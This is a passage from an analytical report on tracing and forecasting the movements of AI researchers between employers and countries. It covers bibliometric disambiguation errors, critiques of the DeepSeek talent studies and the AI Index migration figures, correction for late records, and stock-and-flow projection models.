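*PR(i)* is the score of company *i*, *N* is the number of companies, *w(j,i)* is the number of workers who moved from company *j* to company *i*, and *s(j)* is the number who left *j* for any company in the network. The sum covers every company *j*, and α is 0.85. If ten AI workers leave a company and six of them join Amazon, Amazon receives six-tenths of that company's score, multiplied by 0.85.

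In 2022 the top tenth of hiring companies received 73 per cent of the AI workers who moved, up from 56 per cent in 2010. Some of this increase may come from better data coverage. When the data contain few moves, most hiring companies have only one or two arrivals, so hiring looks evenly spread. In Southeast Asia in 2010, for example, only eight companies had any AI arrivals, and all eight had the same number.

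The network is a poor source for alignment and evaluation because it covers only companies listed on a stock exchange. That leaves out universities, non-profits such as METR, government institutes, and OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was listed during the period. Google DeepMind is included only as part of its owner, Alphabet, so a move there from another part of Google doesn't count. The analysis also drops moves between its three markets (the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia) and stops in 2022 because coverage of job changes gets worse after that. An institute could use the same dating rule to track evaluators, but would need to choose its own employers and search terms.

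### Searching with language models

Looking people up by hand limits most of these studies to a few thousand careers. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) estimated that a skilled coder needs 15 minutes per person, at a cost of $6.25. At that rate, looking up MacroPolo's 867 authors from 2022 would take about 217 hours and cost about $5,400.

Language models can do some of this work at least as well as people. In a test on the biographies of 197 Chinese officials, the leading models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than human coders did. The coders were especially likely to miss events in long careers with overlapping posts. But the models and the coders were given the same prepared encyclopaedia articles, so the test didn't measure whether a model can find the right person's page. A model searching for Zhao Lan's page may return that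 of her namesake in Shanghai, and using it would be a merge error even if the model read it accurately.

Career records can also be incomplete. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) used a language model to read the profiles of more than 63,000 AI researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and 22 per cent did not disclose whether they worked in academia or industry. An analyst should tell the model to leave a field blank when the information is missing and to give the page and sentence that support each entry, because it may otherwise make up a plausible employer.

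*Career Mobility of Planning Alumni in the United States* (2026) used two models to check each other's classifications of 130,301 LinkedIn profiles of urban-planning graduates. It excluded the longest 2.6 per cent of profiles because of length limits. The people excluded may well have changed jobs most often, so a mobility study should split long profiles into parts instead of dropping them.

When two models disagree, a person can check the original page. Checking a random sample of the cases where they agree is also worthwhile, since both may have used the same outdated profile. If Zhao had not updated her profile since leaving Pittsburgh, every model that relied on it would wrongly place her there.

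### Privacy law and site terms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to names, degrees and jobs even when they are copied from public pages. An analyst who traces people in Europe needs a legal basis and normally has to inform them. The law waives the duty to inform for research when informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, but the analyst must still protect the data, for example by storing names separately from career records. People can also object to being included.

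Websites add their own restrictions. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids automated copying of profiles. In 2022, an American appeals court found that copying public profiles probably did not break the federal law against computer hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ Labs, the data company LinkedIn was fighting in the case, had still breached the user agreement. Analysts who want large amounts of LinkedIn data therefore mostly buy it from suppliers, whose licences can prevent them from sharing it. Li and colleagues offer their code on request, but anyone repeating the study must license the records.

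ASPI also now requires a paid licence for most of its tracker. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists three technologies that remain free, none of them machine learning, and gives June 2027 as the planned date for the next update of the talent flows. ORCID is easier to work with because it publishes a file of its public records that anyone may reuse.

Removing names does little to protect privacy in a field as small as evaluation. A table showing one evaluator with a first degree from Pakistan, a PhD from Oxford and a job in Oslo identifies her to most of her colleagues. Analysts can merge small groups before publishing, but this removes some of the detail by country and institution that a forecaster needs.

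## Checking reconstructed careers against known ones

An analyst who has reconstructed thousands of careers can estimate how many are wrong by checking a few hundred by hand. The estimate is useful only if the analyst picks those careers at random and checks them against a source other than the database used to reconstruct them.

### Drawing and coding the sample

The analyst should divide the researchers into groups and sample each group separately (stratified sampling). Country and career stage are good ways to divide them, because disambiguation is harder for Chinese and Korean names, and newcomers have few papers for a program to compare. If early-career researchers in China make up 10 per cent of a list, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them. The analyst can instead draw 100 and give each one less weight in the overall error rate.

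Sampling people from an independent list, such as employers' staff pages, is better than sampling author records from the database. If a program has split one person's papers into three records, that person has three chances of being sampled, and each record may look correct by itself. Sampling records also misses anyone who doesn't have one.

The true careers can come from CVs or from the researchers themselves. Researchers asked to approve a finished history may overlook mistakes in it, so the analyst should ask for their own account first. Two coders then enter each career independently, without seeing the reconstructed version. If they often disagree, for example about whether a three-month visit counts as a move, the coding rule is probably unclear. Their disagreements also limit how precisely the check can measure errors. If they disagree about 5 per cent of moves, the check can't show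 that a database gets only 2 per cent wrong.

Errors about people, moves and dates affect a forecast differently, so the analyst should report them separately. Suppose that by the end of 2026 a database has all of Zhao Lan's papers in one record and identifies her move correctly, but dates it to March 2026 instead of September 2024. The wrong date doesn't affect an estimate of how many evaluators Britain has in 2027, but an estimate of how many arrived in 2024 would leave her out, just as if the database had missed her altogether.

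### Precision and recall for moves

Two measures summarise the errors about moves:

*precision = real moves in the data / all moves in the data*

*recall = real moves in the data / all real moves*

Low precision means many moves in the data never happened, and low recall means many real moves are missing. Before calculating either, the analyst has to decide when a move in the data matches a real one. A reasonable rule is that both countries must be right and the date within 18 months of the actual date.

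Elena Marín, the invented researcher who emigrated from Spain to the United States in January 2021, had five moves under the loose rules and one under the strict rules. Only one of the five matches her real move, so the loose rules have a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, while the strict rules score 100 per cent on both. But her first American paper appeared in April 2022, 15 months after she moved, so both sets of rules would score zero on both measures if the analyst allowed an error of only six months. Published precision and recall figures therefore mean little unless the analyst also states the tolerance for dates.

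### Why accurate paper records can produce mostly false moves

Suppose 1,000 researchers have each written ten papers, and a database assigns 98 per cent of these 10,000 papers to the right person. Half of the 200 misassigned papers have an address in another country, and each of these 100 is in a different researcher's record. Eighty of them fall in the middle of a career and create two false moves each, one out and one back. The other 20 fall at the beginning or end of a career and create one false move each, which brings the total to 180 false moves.

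Suppose also that 40 of the researchers moved abroad once each, which is close to the worldwide share of mobile authors that Robinson-Garcia and colleagues found. If the data contain 36 of these 40 real moves, they contain 216 moves in total, of which 180 (83 per cent) are false.

An analyst could count a move only when two successive papers come from the new country. The last column shows a plausible result.

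| | Every change of country counts | Two successive papers required |
|---|---|---|
| Real moves in the data | 36 | 30 |
| False moves in the data | 180 | 10 |
| Precision | 17% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |

The second rule is clearly better for measuring moves between countries, although it misses people who have published only once since moving. The choice matters less for counting the researchers in each country, because a stray paper in mid-career puts a researcher in the wrong country only temporarily.

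Precision also depends on how often the group moves. If 400 of the 1,000 researchers had moved and recall were still 90 per cent, 360 of the 540 moves in the data would be real, even though the database would be no more accurate. Anyone forecasting the supply of evaluators therefore needs to test the database on evaluators, or at least on people who change countries about as often.

Measuring recall takes a large sample when moves are rare. At the worldwide rate, a random sample of 400 researchers would include about 15 who had moved abroad. If the data missed two of them, the estimated recall would be 87 per cent, but the true figure could be between about 60 and 98 per cent. Precision is easier to measure, because the analyst can draw moves directly from the data and check each one.

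### Published tests of author records

Most published tests measure whether papers are in the right author record, not whether the career moves inferred from those records happened. In these tests, recall is the share of a person's papers that the record contains, and precision is the share of the record's papers that belong to that person.

Scopus author records have been very accurate for established researchers. In 2015, the records for Japanese researchers had a recall of about 98 per cent and a precision of about 99 per cent when compared with KAKEN, Japan's largest database of research grants. KAKEN is a good reference because it gives every researcher a unique number.

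Moves have also been compared for winners of the Leibniz Prize, a leading German research award. The countries on their papers from 1996 to 2015 matched their CVs well enough to make Scopus a suitable source on their mobility. About 68 per cent of the laureates had a single Scopus record, and using only each laureate's largest record would still have found about 97 per cent of their papers. A random check found no papers by other people. Some of the disagreements about moves came from incomplete CVs. But laureates have long publication lists, and most have far fewer namesakes than a researcher called Lan Zhao, so their results are a poor guide to results for junior evaluators.

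The results for OpenAlex are worse. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested it on 900 authors from each of China, the United States and Europe. They used language models with web search to decide whether different e-mail addresses belonged to the same person. Among the Chinese authors, 87 had more than one OpenAlex record and 72 had none. Among the American authors, 54 had more than one and 108 had none. Precision was not high in any region.

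The test probably understates the problem for Chinese names, because Zhao and Chen first discarded every name linked to more than three e-mail addresses, which would have removed many of the most common names. The language models may also have made mistakes. The test covered only papers in highly ranked journals, while much AI research appears at conferences.

Zhao and Chen also found that 162 of the 463 papers they examined in OpenAlex had a different publication year in Clarivate's database. Some of the differences may come from papers that appeared online in one year and in print the next. Whatever the cause, if a researcher's first paper from a new country has the wrong year, the move will be dated wrongly too.

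Porter compared OpenAlex with the records that 30 institutions keep of their own researchers' papers. Those records confirmed 50.4 per cent of the papers that OpenAlex assigned to these researchers, compared with 69.6 per cent for Dimensions, a rival database that Porter's employer produces. The unconfirmed papers are not necessarily wrong assignments, because most were missing from the institution's records altogether, and some of those may be the researchers' own papers that nobody had entered. Porter did not check a sample by hand, which he acknowledges someone should do before anyone relies on the findings.

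Another of his tests suggests that merge errors are a large part of the problem. He took authors whose lists of papers were identical in ORCID and Dimensions, and compared those lists with OpenAlex's. About 39 per cent of the authors had more papers in OpenAlex and 23 per cent had fewer. Random errors should add papers about as often as they remove them, whereas merging two people's records can only add papers. The test excluded anyone with five or fewer papers, so it doesn't cover newcomers.

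The most worrying result for a forecaster is that when Dimensions added a new paper to the record of a researcher whose earlier papers were well confirmed, OpenAlex assigned it to the same person only 79 per cent of the time. When OpenAlex added the paper, Dimensions agreed 96 per cent of the time. Two-thirds of the papers that OpenAlex failed to match were in author records it had created since November 2025. An analyst who followed a fixed list of OpenAlex records would therefore gradually lose track of people who were still publishing.

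Filtering removes some of these errors. Accepting a record only when the institution confirmed at least half of its papers would remove 58 per cent of the unconfirmed papers and only 6 per cent of the confirmed ones. Even without an independent list, an analyst can exclude records that are clearly impossible. Porter found 137,947 OpenAlex author records with more than 40 institutions each. OpenAlex also puts names it could not disambiguate under one placeholder author, who would appear to be the most mobile researcher in the data if the record were not removed.

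Analysts can also keep known errors as permanent tests. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found the researcher Lijun Sun split across five OpenAlex records and now uses his case to check its corrections. A search for similar cases found 164 possible splits. Merging them all would have added at most about 123 links to a network of 83,035, which is negligible for a map of co-authors. But in a study of mobility, the same splits could hide a large share of the moves in a small field.

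### The studies of DeepSeek's authors

The Hoover Institution's work on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek draws conclusions about American policy from the OpenAlex records of several hundred people, most of whom have Chinese names. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) starts with the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. It reports finding OpenAlex records for 211 and affiliations for 201, but describes no check of this data against CVs. The June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors.

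| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Authors with only Chinese affiliations | 111 | 145 |
| Share of those with known affiliations | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Lowest possible share of all authors | 49.8% | 40.7% |
| Highest possible share of all authors | 59.6% | 64.6% |

The last two rows show how much the missing data could matter. In 2026, 85 of the 356 authors had no known affiliations. The share of all authors with purely Chinese careers would be about 41 per cent (145 / 356) if none of those 85 had such a career, and about 65 per cent (230 / 356) if all of them did. The decline from 55.2 to 53.5 per cent is therefore far too small to be evidence of a real change.

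The update's claim that over half of the researchers have never had an affiliation outside China is probably still right. It would hold for all 356 authors if at least 34 of the 85 missing authors, or 40 per cent, had only had affiliations in China. In 2025, the ten authors with an OpenAlex record but no affiliation averaged only 4.4 publications. Zegart and Johnston thought these ten were likely to be junior, and junior staff have had less time to work abroad.

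### Affiliations in place of education

These bounds depend on the known affiliations being correct and complete. They also don't show where anyone studied, because OpenAlex does not record degrees. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) nevertheless states that more than half of the researchers "never left China for schooling or work". A researcher who earned a master's degree in Illinois but published nothing there would be counted in that group.

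Zegart and Johnston also report that 197 of the 201 authors had at least one Chinese affiliation, past or present. This is weak evidence that they were educated in China, since a job at DeepSeek would count as a Chinese affiliation. The other four had also written papers for DeepSeek, but their records list only foreign institutions, such as Intel in Britain and Purdue University in America. Some of these records may belong to other people with the same names.

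Merge errors or bad matches probably affect the American affiliations too. The study's list of 65 American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, Creative Commons, the infant charity Zero to Three, and ORCID. Minghua Zhang is among the nine authors with the longest American careers, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York. Stony Brook does have a Minghua Zhang, but he is an atmospheric scientist. The study also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although according to public biographies he studied and worked in China.

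When a namesake's papers are wrongly merged into an author's record, they add citations as well as foreign addresses. Authors with American affiliations would therefore look unusually accomplished even if their time in America had made no difference. Zegart and Johnston did find that this group had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. Merge errors would also make the share of careers spent entirely in China too low, while unrecorded study abroad would make it too high. Nobody can tell which error is larger without looking up the authors' CVs.

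Comparing the two editions also suggests that the records are unstable. In the 2025 study, the Key Team was the 31 people who had co-written all five papers. In the update, it was the 31 who had co-written all seven. Anyone who co-wrote all seven also co-wrote the first five, so these should be the same people, unless the update's stricter rule for including authors changed the lists. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with known affiliations had worked only in China. A year later, only ten members had. This drop is more likely to come from changes in OpenAlex's records than from members taking a second post abroad while still writing papers for DeepSeek.

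### Returns from the United States

In the 2025 study, 49 authors had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for only one year. A one-year affiliation could reflect a real visit, a joint affiliation or a single misassigned paper. According to their latest affiliations, 15 of the 49 were still in the United States and most of the others were in China. The Hoover Institution reports a similar result in 2026, when 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors had ended up in China.

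The update also reports that the length of a stay in America did not predict whether someone returned, but this finding rests on very few people. In the 2025 data, 6 of the 9 authors who had spent at least five years in America had left (67 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 40 (70 per cent). With only nine people, the true rate for long stays could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. The 2026 update has 13 such authors, still too few for a precise estimate.

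Everyone in the study had written a paper for a Chinese company, so even perfect records of their careers would not show that America fails to keep the researchers it trains. Someone who moved from Beijing to Stanford and then stayed at Google would be left out. Measuring the share of researchers who stay requires starting with people who trained in America, as Shvadron and colleagues' study of dissertations did.

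Surprisingly, about 30 per cent of the mobile researchers in a sample of DeepSeek authors had apparently ended up outside China. Some may have been outside collaborators or interns who later left, but other researchers' records may be outdated or belong to someone else.

### Why the authors' citations rose

The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in 2025 and 681 in 2026. The Hoover Institution presents this as a sign that the company's researchers have become stronger, but acknowledges that part of the rise is due to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

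Papers with many authors could explain most of the rise in median citations from 249 to 681. A citation to a paper with 200 authors adds one to each author's total. If everyone in the pool had signed a paper that gained 432 citations during the year, the median would have risen by that amount without any new papers. The two medians also describe different groups, since the update added authors and changed the rule for including them. The Key Team's baseline is also uncertain, because the 2025 study reported a median of 501 but the update gives the earlier figure as roughly 700.

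Zegart and Johnston used citations to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press reports had suggested, and compared them with the people listed on a system card for OpenAI's o1 model. The median OpenAI author had 338 citations, compared with 249 for the median DeepSeek author. The Key Team, who signed every one of DeepSeek's papers, had a higher median than the OpenAI authors, but they should be compared with a similar core group at OpenAI, not with everyone on a single author list. To find out whether DeepSeek is hiring more accomplished people, an analyst could compare the citations each year's recruits had before they joined.

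## Researchers who stop publishing and moves recorded late

Even an error-free database would misplace researchers who have changed jobs and published nothing since. Some of them will publish again and reappear in the data, but the analyst can't yet tell which ones.

### Finding authors on payrolls

The best evidence on people who stop publishing comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which links authors to American payroll records. The papers come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a predecessor of OpenAlex, and the job records come from a Census Bureau database based on state unemployment insurance records. The database covers more than 95 per cent of private-sector employment and gives each worker's employer and earnings every quarter.

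Papers don't give an author's date of birth or home address, so Akcigit and colleagues matched authors in three stages. They first searched Census records for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. They then matched the institution to an employer in the Census Bureau's business register, by tax number where they had one and by name and location otherwise. Finally, they looked for a job connecting one of those people to that employer within two years of the paper's publication.

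Suppose the payroll data were recent enough to include Zhao Lan, the invented evaluator, who published from Pittsburgh in 2022. If five people called Lan Zhao lived nearby and her university had employed only one of them between 2020 and 2024, that person would be the match. But if Zhao had lived on a stipend that didn't count as employment, there might be no match, or she might be matched to a namesake in the university's accounts office.

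The procedure matched 63 per cent of paper-author pairs, and 81 per cent of papers had at least one matched author. It missed people who lived far from the institution they listed, and it had trouble matching the 16 per cent of authors whose first or last name was only a single letter. The match rate was stable over time, so it probably doesn't explain the trends in the results. But it doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct.

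Akcigit and colleagues counted someone as an AI researcher if they had published most in artificial intelligence or in one of six related fields, such as computer vision or data science. They identified 42,000 such people between 2001 and 2021, about 6,500 of whom had worked both in universities and outside them. Census data also include place of birth, so the study needed no proxy for where researchers came from. Among AI researchers in industry, the share born in the United States fell from 51 per cent in 2001–2010 to 45 per cent in 2011–2021, while the share born in China rose from 15 to 19 per cent.

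### Publishing after a move to industry

By 2019, 68 per cent of the AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27 to 32 per cent. An analyst who used papers to estimate where researchers worked would therefore have placed about two-thirds of them in universities instead of one-third. On these figures, academics published roughly 4.5 times as many papers per person as industry researchers, although the exact ratio depends on how the study credited joint papers.

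The 68 per cent probably overstates how many people were doing research in industry. The study counts someone as an AI researcher from their first paper onward, and it has data on employers and earnings but not job titles, so a graduate who wrote three papers on computer vision and then became a product manager would still be included. "Industry" also covers nearly everything outside higher education, so a hospital or a non-profit such as METR would count.

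To measure how a move affects publishing, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia with people of the same age and field who changed jobs within it. They included only moves that looked permanent, with four years in academia before the move and four years outside it, counting the year of the move. They ignored the year just before the move, when people may already be looking for work, so the table compares each year with the second year before the move.

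| Time since the move | Papers per year, relative to academics who changed jobs |
|---|---|
| Year of the move | −25% |
| One year | −49% |
| Two years | −59% |
| Three years | −65% |

The paper also gives the last figure as 64 and 63 per cent in places, but these differences are small compared with the margin of error, about 57 to 71 per cent. The decline is gradual, probably in part because people are still publishing work they did at university. Those papers may list the old address, as Zhao's last thesis chapter did, and make the researcher seem not to have moved.

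For career tracing, the chance of publishing anything in a year matters more than the number of papers. Among researchers who moved to industry, that chance started at 65 per cent and fell by 30 percentage points relative to the comparison group of academics. (Akcigit and colleagues call this a one-third reduction, but 30 is nearly half of 65.) If the academics' rate had stayed the same, about 35 per cent of those who moved would publish in a given year. An analyst who counted only that year's authors would miss the other 65 per cent.

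Most of the missing researchers have not gone back to universities. About 70 per cent of those who left academia stayed in industry over the next five years, and those who moved permanently earned 63 per cent more than academics who changed jobs. Patents would identify only a few of them, because the chance of receiving a patent in a given year rose only from about 4 to 10 per cent after a move. The number of patents per person rose by 530 per cent, but from a very low level.

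These estimates cover moves between 2004 and 2018. The largest AI companies have since become more secretive, so the decline in publishing may now be steeper. It may also differ for alignment researchers, some of whom join companies that publish a lot of safety work.

### What the payroll data leave out

The payroll data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and much of the recent growth in safety organisations. They also cover only jobs in the United States. If Zhao were in them, her move to London would look the same as if she had stopped working. The data also exclude income from contracts and consulting, so they miss some evaluation work, since companies sometimes hire outside experts for a few weeks to test a model.

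The study starts with authors, so it leaves out people who have never published. Census rules also forbid publishing statistics on very small groups, so even an analyst with newer data and permission to use them probably couldn't publish the number of evaluators at one company. Looking people up by hand can find some of those who no longer publish, as in a follow-up of 100 Chinese-origin researchers.

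### The same moves in OpenAlex

Other researchers have studied the move to industry using publications alone. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the flows in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). Jurowetzki and Hain then worked with new colleagues on *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), which used OpenAlex. They found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that the research of those who moved tended to be less novel and have less impact afterwards.

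The payroll data support the finding about age. In 2021, about 6.6 per cent of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1 per cent of older ones. OpenAlex therefore seems adequate for identifying what kind of researcher moves. It is much less suitable for counting moves, because someone who joins a company and never publishes from there appears only as an academic who stopped publishing.

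The finding about novelty has the same weakness, because it covers only papers that companies allowed their staff to publish. If a company keeps its most original work secret, its researchers' papers may become less novel even when their research doesn't.

The loss may be especially large for studies that choose researchers from conferences. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found, in data on 150,000 computer science researchers, that publications at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to academia. A NeurIPS sample like MacroPolo's is therefore likely to contain many people who will later join a company and publish less.

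### How late records create a false collapse

The delay in recording moves can distort a trend even if every researcher eventually reappears. Suppose that 100 people move to a country every year, and that the data include 35 per cent of moves after one year, 70 per cent after two, 90 per cent after three and all of them after four. At the end of 2025, an analyst would see 100 moves for 2021, 90 for 2022, 70 for 2023 and 35 for 2024. Migration would appear to have fallen by 65 per cent in three years, and by half between 2023 and 2024.

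The correction is to divide by the share normally recorded after that much time:

*estimated moves = recorded moves / share recorded so far*

| Year of move | Recorded by end of 2025 | Share recorded | Corrected estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 100% | 100 | – |
| 2022 | 90 | 90% | 100 | 93–107 |
| 2023 | 70 | 70% | 100 | 87–113 |
| 2024 | 35 | 35% | 100 | 73–127 |

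The ranges account for chance variation in which moves have been recorded so far. If *N* is the estimated number of moves and *s* the share recorded, the standard error is about √(*N*(1 − *s*)/*s*). For 2024 this is 13.6 moves, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of about 27. A real 25% fall in moves in the latest year could therefore easily go unnoticed.

The range also assumes that the analyst knows the recorded share. If the true share for 2024 were 25 per cent, the data would contain 25 moves, and dividing by the assumed 0.35 would give an estimate of 71. The same ten-point error would matter much less for 2022, when 80 recorded moves would become 89.

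An analyst can estimate the shares from dated copies of the same database. For example, a copy from the end of 2022 shows how many of the 2021 moves had been recorded after one year. This works only if the database's software has not changed in the meantime and people still publish or update their profiles about as quickly as before.

Analysts should also estimate the share of moves recorded so far separately for universities and companies. Suppose that 100 people move each year, and that after one year the data include 50 per cent of moves to universities and 20 per cent of moves to companies. If half the people go to each, the overall share is 35 per cent. If 70 of the 100 later go to companies, the data will include only 29 moves after one year, and dividing by 35 per cent will give an estimate of 83. The analyst would then report a 17 per cent fall in migration, although only the mix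 of destinations had changed.

For people who join companies, even 35, 70 and 90 per cent may be too high. If each had an independent 35 per cent chance of publishing each year, 58 per cent would have published within two years and 73 per cent within three. But some people publish regularly and others never publish again, so the share would probably level off sooner. Missing affiliations in OpenAlex would lower it further. Dividing by the recorded share can't account for people who never reappear, unless the analyst can count them from payroll data or CVs.

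The correction also requires late records to show when the move happened. Profiles usually do, because someone who updates theirs in 2026 can still enter a job that began in 2024. Papers usually date the move too late, so an analyst who dated Zhao's move by her first London paper and also scaled up the 2024 count could count her once in that year and again in 2026. With publication data, it is better to estimate the usual delay from CVs and shift the dates back. Requiring a minimum stay before counting a move also delays the counting of recent moves, so it can produce the same false collapse.

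### The reported fall in moves to the United States

The same problem may affect recent figures on AI migration. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017 and 80 per cent in the last year alone. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), repeats both figures without mentioning late records.

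Together, the two figures imply a much smaller decline before the latest year. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, 11 moved in the latest year. If that was an 80 per cent drop from the year before, 55 moved in that earlier year, about 45 per cent fewer than in 2017. If the latest year is 2025, the number fell by an average of 8 per cent a year for seven years and then by 80 per cent in the eighth.

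The data come from Zeki, a British company that compiles careers from public web pages and purchased records. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, they cover 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. The appendix acknowledges that people often update their profiles late, especially after a layoff or career break. To deal with this, Zeki carries a person's last known country forward to 2025 if the record has no later information, and it smooths the trends with a 12-month moving average.

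Neither step corrects for missing moves. If an engineer left Bangalore for Seattle in March 2025 and had not updated her profile, Zeki would carry her forward as a resident of India. A moving average would smooth the line without adding her move. The appendix doesn't mention adjusting recent years upward to account for late updates, so part of the reported fall is probably due to moves that had not yet been recorded.

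The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the records for 2017 are complete and that the percentages refer to 2025.

| Share of 2024 moves recorded | Share of 2025 moves recorded | Real fall, 2024–2025 | Real fall, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| 70% | 35% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% | 21% |

The second row uses the shares from the invented example and still leaves a large fall. Late records would explain the entire drop in the last year only if the share of moves included in the data were five times as large for 2024 as for 2025. That is possible if Zeki collected the data before the end of 2025, but Stanford HAI doesn't give the collection date or the usual delay in recording moves.

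### Arrivals or net flow

It is also unclear which measure fell by 80 per cent. The headline refers to people moving to the United States, but the chapter's chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Stanford HAI places the claim beside this chart in the web version of the chapter. American net flow fell by 92 per cent, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

Net flow can drop sharply when arrivals barely change. If 1,000 people arrive in one year and 870 leave, the net gain is 130. If 900 arrive the next year and 874 leave, the net gain is 26, which is 80 per cent lower even though arrivals fell by only 10 per cent. If Stanford HAI calculated its percentages from net flow, we can learn very little from them about how many people still move to America.

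The numbers behind the chart are small. All the values for 2025 are multiples of one-twelfth, so they are almost certainly monthly averages. If so, America's net gain in 2025 was 312 people, compared with about 3,900 at the peak. Zeki counts about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so the gain was 0.14 per cent of the total.

The values for the 21 countries also add up to almost exactly zero. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Zeki counted only moves among those countries. In that case, the chart would leave out people moving directly between China and America, because China is not one of the 21. Yet China is the most common foreign birthplace among the industry researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data.

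### Whether visas and funding caused a real fall

Some of the fall was probably real. In 2025 the American government paused student visa interviews for several weeks, cut research grants and introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. The grant cuts could also have led more researchers to leave, reducing net flow further. Stanford HAI mentions immigration policy and the location of investment and jobs as context but doesn't test whether they caused the decline.

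The timing fits only partly. The H-1B fee began in late September, too late to affect most of the year's arrivals. The pause in student visas mainly affected people starting degrees, many of whom would not yet have the record of AI work needed to appear in Zeki's data. American companies were also competing fiercely for experienced AI researchers that year, which should have attracted some people from abroad.

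Zeki Data had predicted a shift before most of the 2025 moves took place. In its April 2025 press release, *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent*, the company claimed that American dominance was "fast eroding" as leading researchers chose to go elsewhere. This isn't independent support for the AI Index figures, because Zeki supplied those too, and it benefits commercially from attention to its data.

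The chart doesn't show many people going to other countries instead. Britain had the second-largest net gain in 2025, at only 62 people, while Canada and Germany had net losses. India's net loss, which had been far larger a few years earlier, shrank to about 200. Tighter visa rules could produce this pattern if people who would have left India stayed there. Late records could produce it too, because an unrecorded move from India to America reduces both India's recorded loss and America's recorded gain.

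A fall in migration to the United States is therefore plausible, but the 80 per cent figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast. Comparing arrivals across countries would help, because late profile updates should reduce recorded arrivals everywhere, while American visa rules should mainly affect the United States. Visa and border records could provide a check that doesn't rely on profile updates. Zeki could also test the figure by publishing how many arrivals in 2024 its data showed a year ago and how many they show now. If that number has risen considerably, the number for 2025 will probably rise too.

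## Projecting numbers forward and testing the projection

To make a forecast, an analyst who knows how many researchers a country has, and how many come and go, still needs a rule for estimating next year's number from this year's. The simplest rule uses only past totals, while the most detailed uses the career histories of thousands of people.

### From trend lines to stocks and flows

Trend extrapolation continues a past trend into the future. Physics World describes a typical example, a study of who leads collaborations between Chinese and American scientists. The share of team leaders at Chinese institutions rose from 30 per cent in 2010–2012 to 45 per cent in 2023, or about 1.25 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 50 per cent in 2027. The study's own projection is parity in computer science by 2028. Extrapolation takes only minutes to calculate, but it doesn't explain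 why the trend should continue.

The stock-and-flow equation needs more data but at least shows what the forecast depends on. If a yearly stay rate covers both people who leave the country and people who leave the work, it becomes:

*next year's stock = stay rate × this year's stock + arrivals + new entrants*

In the invented country that went from 200 evaluation researchers to 225 in a year, 170 of the original 200 stayed and 55 people joined. The stay rate was therefore 85 per cent. If the stay rate and the number joining each year never change, the country will have 246 evaluation researchers after two years and 334 after ten. The number eventually levels off at about 367, because 15 per cent of 367 is 55, so as many people leave each year as join.

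An analyst with only the two totals might add 25 people every year, which gives 450 after ten years, or assume the total grows by 12.5 per cent a year, which gives 649. All three forecasts give the same number for the first year, so a one-year test could not show which was best.

### A transition matrix for two countries

The stock-and-flow equation does not distinguish first-year doctoral students from lab heads. A transition matrix gives each group its own probabilities of staying, moving and leaving research. The matrix below is for two invented countries, Norland and Sudland. "Staff" means anyone with a research job.

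| Position this year | Norland student next year | Norland staff | Sudland student | Sudland staff | Left research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland student | 80% | 12% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Norland staff | 0% | 92% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Sudland student | 0% | 6% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Sudland staff | 0% | 3% | 0% | 91% | 6% |

Norland starts with 400 students and 1,000 staff, and Sudland with 600 of each. Every year 100 new students start in Norland and 200 in Sudland. To find Norland's staff after one year, the analyst multiplies each group by its chance of ending up there and adds the results:

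*0.92 × 1,000 + 0.12 × 400 + 0.06 × 600 + 0.03 × 600 = 1,022*

Repeating this for every group and year gives the forecast:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland students | 400 | 420 | 436 | 449 |
| Norland staff | 1,000 | 1,022 | 1,051 | 1,084 |
| Sudland students | 600 | 680 | 744 | 795 |
| Sudland staff | 600 | 642 | 689 | 740 |

By the third year, the two countries have almost the same number of researchers if students are included, about 1,530 each, but Norland still has nearly 50% more staff than Sudland. A count of conference authors would show Sudland catching up but miss the gap in staff, because it combines students and staff.

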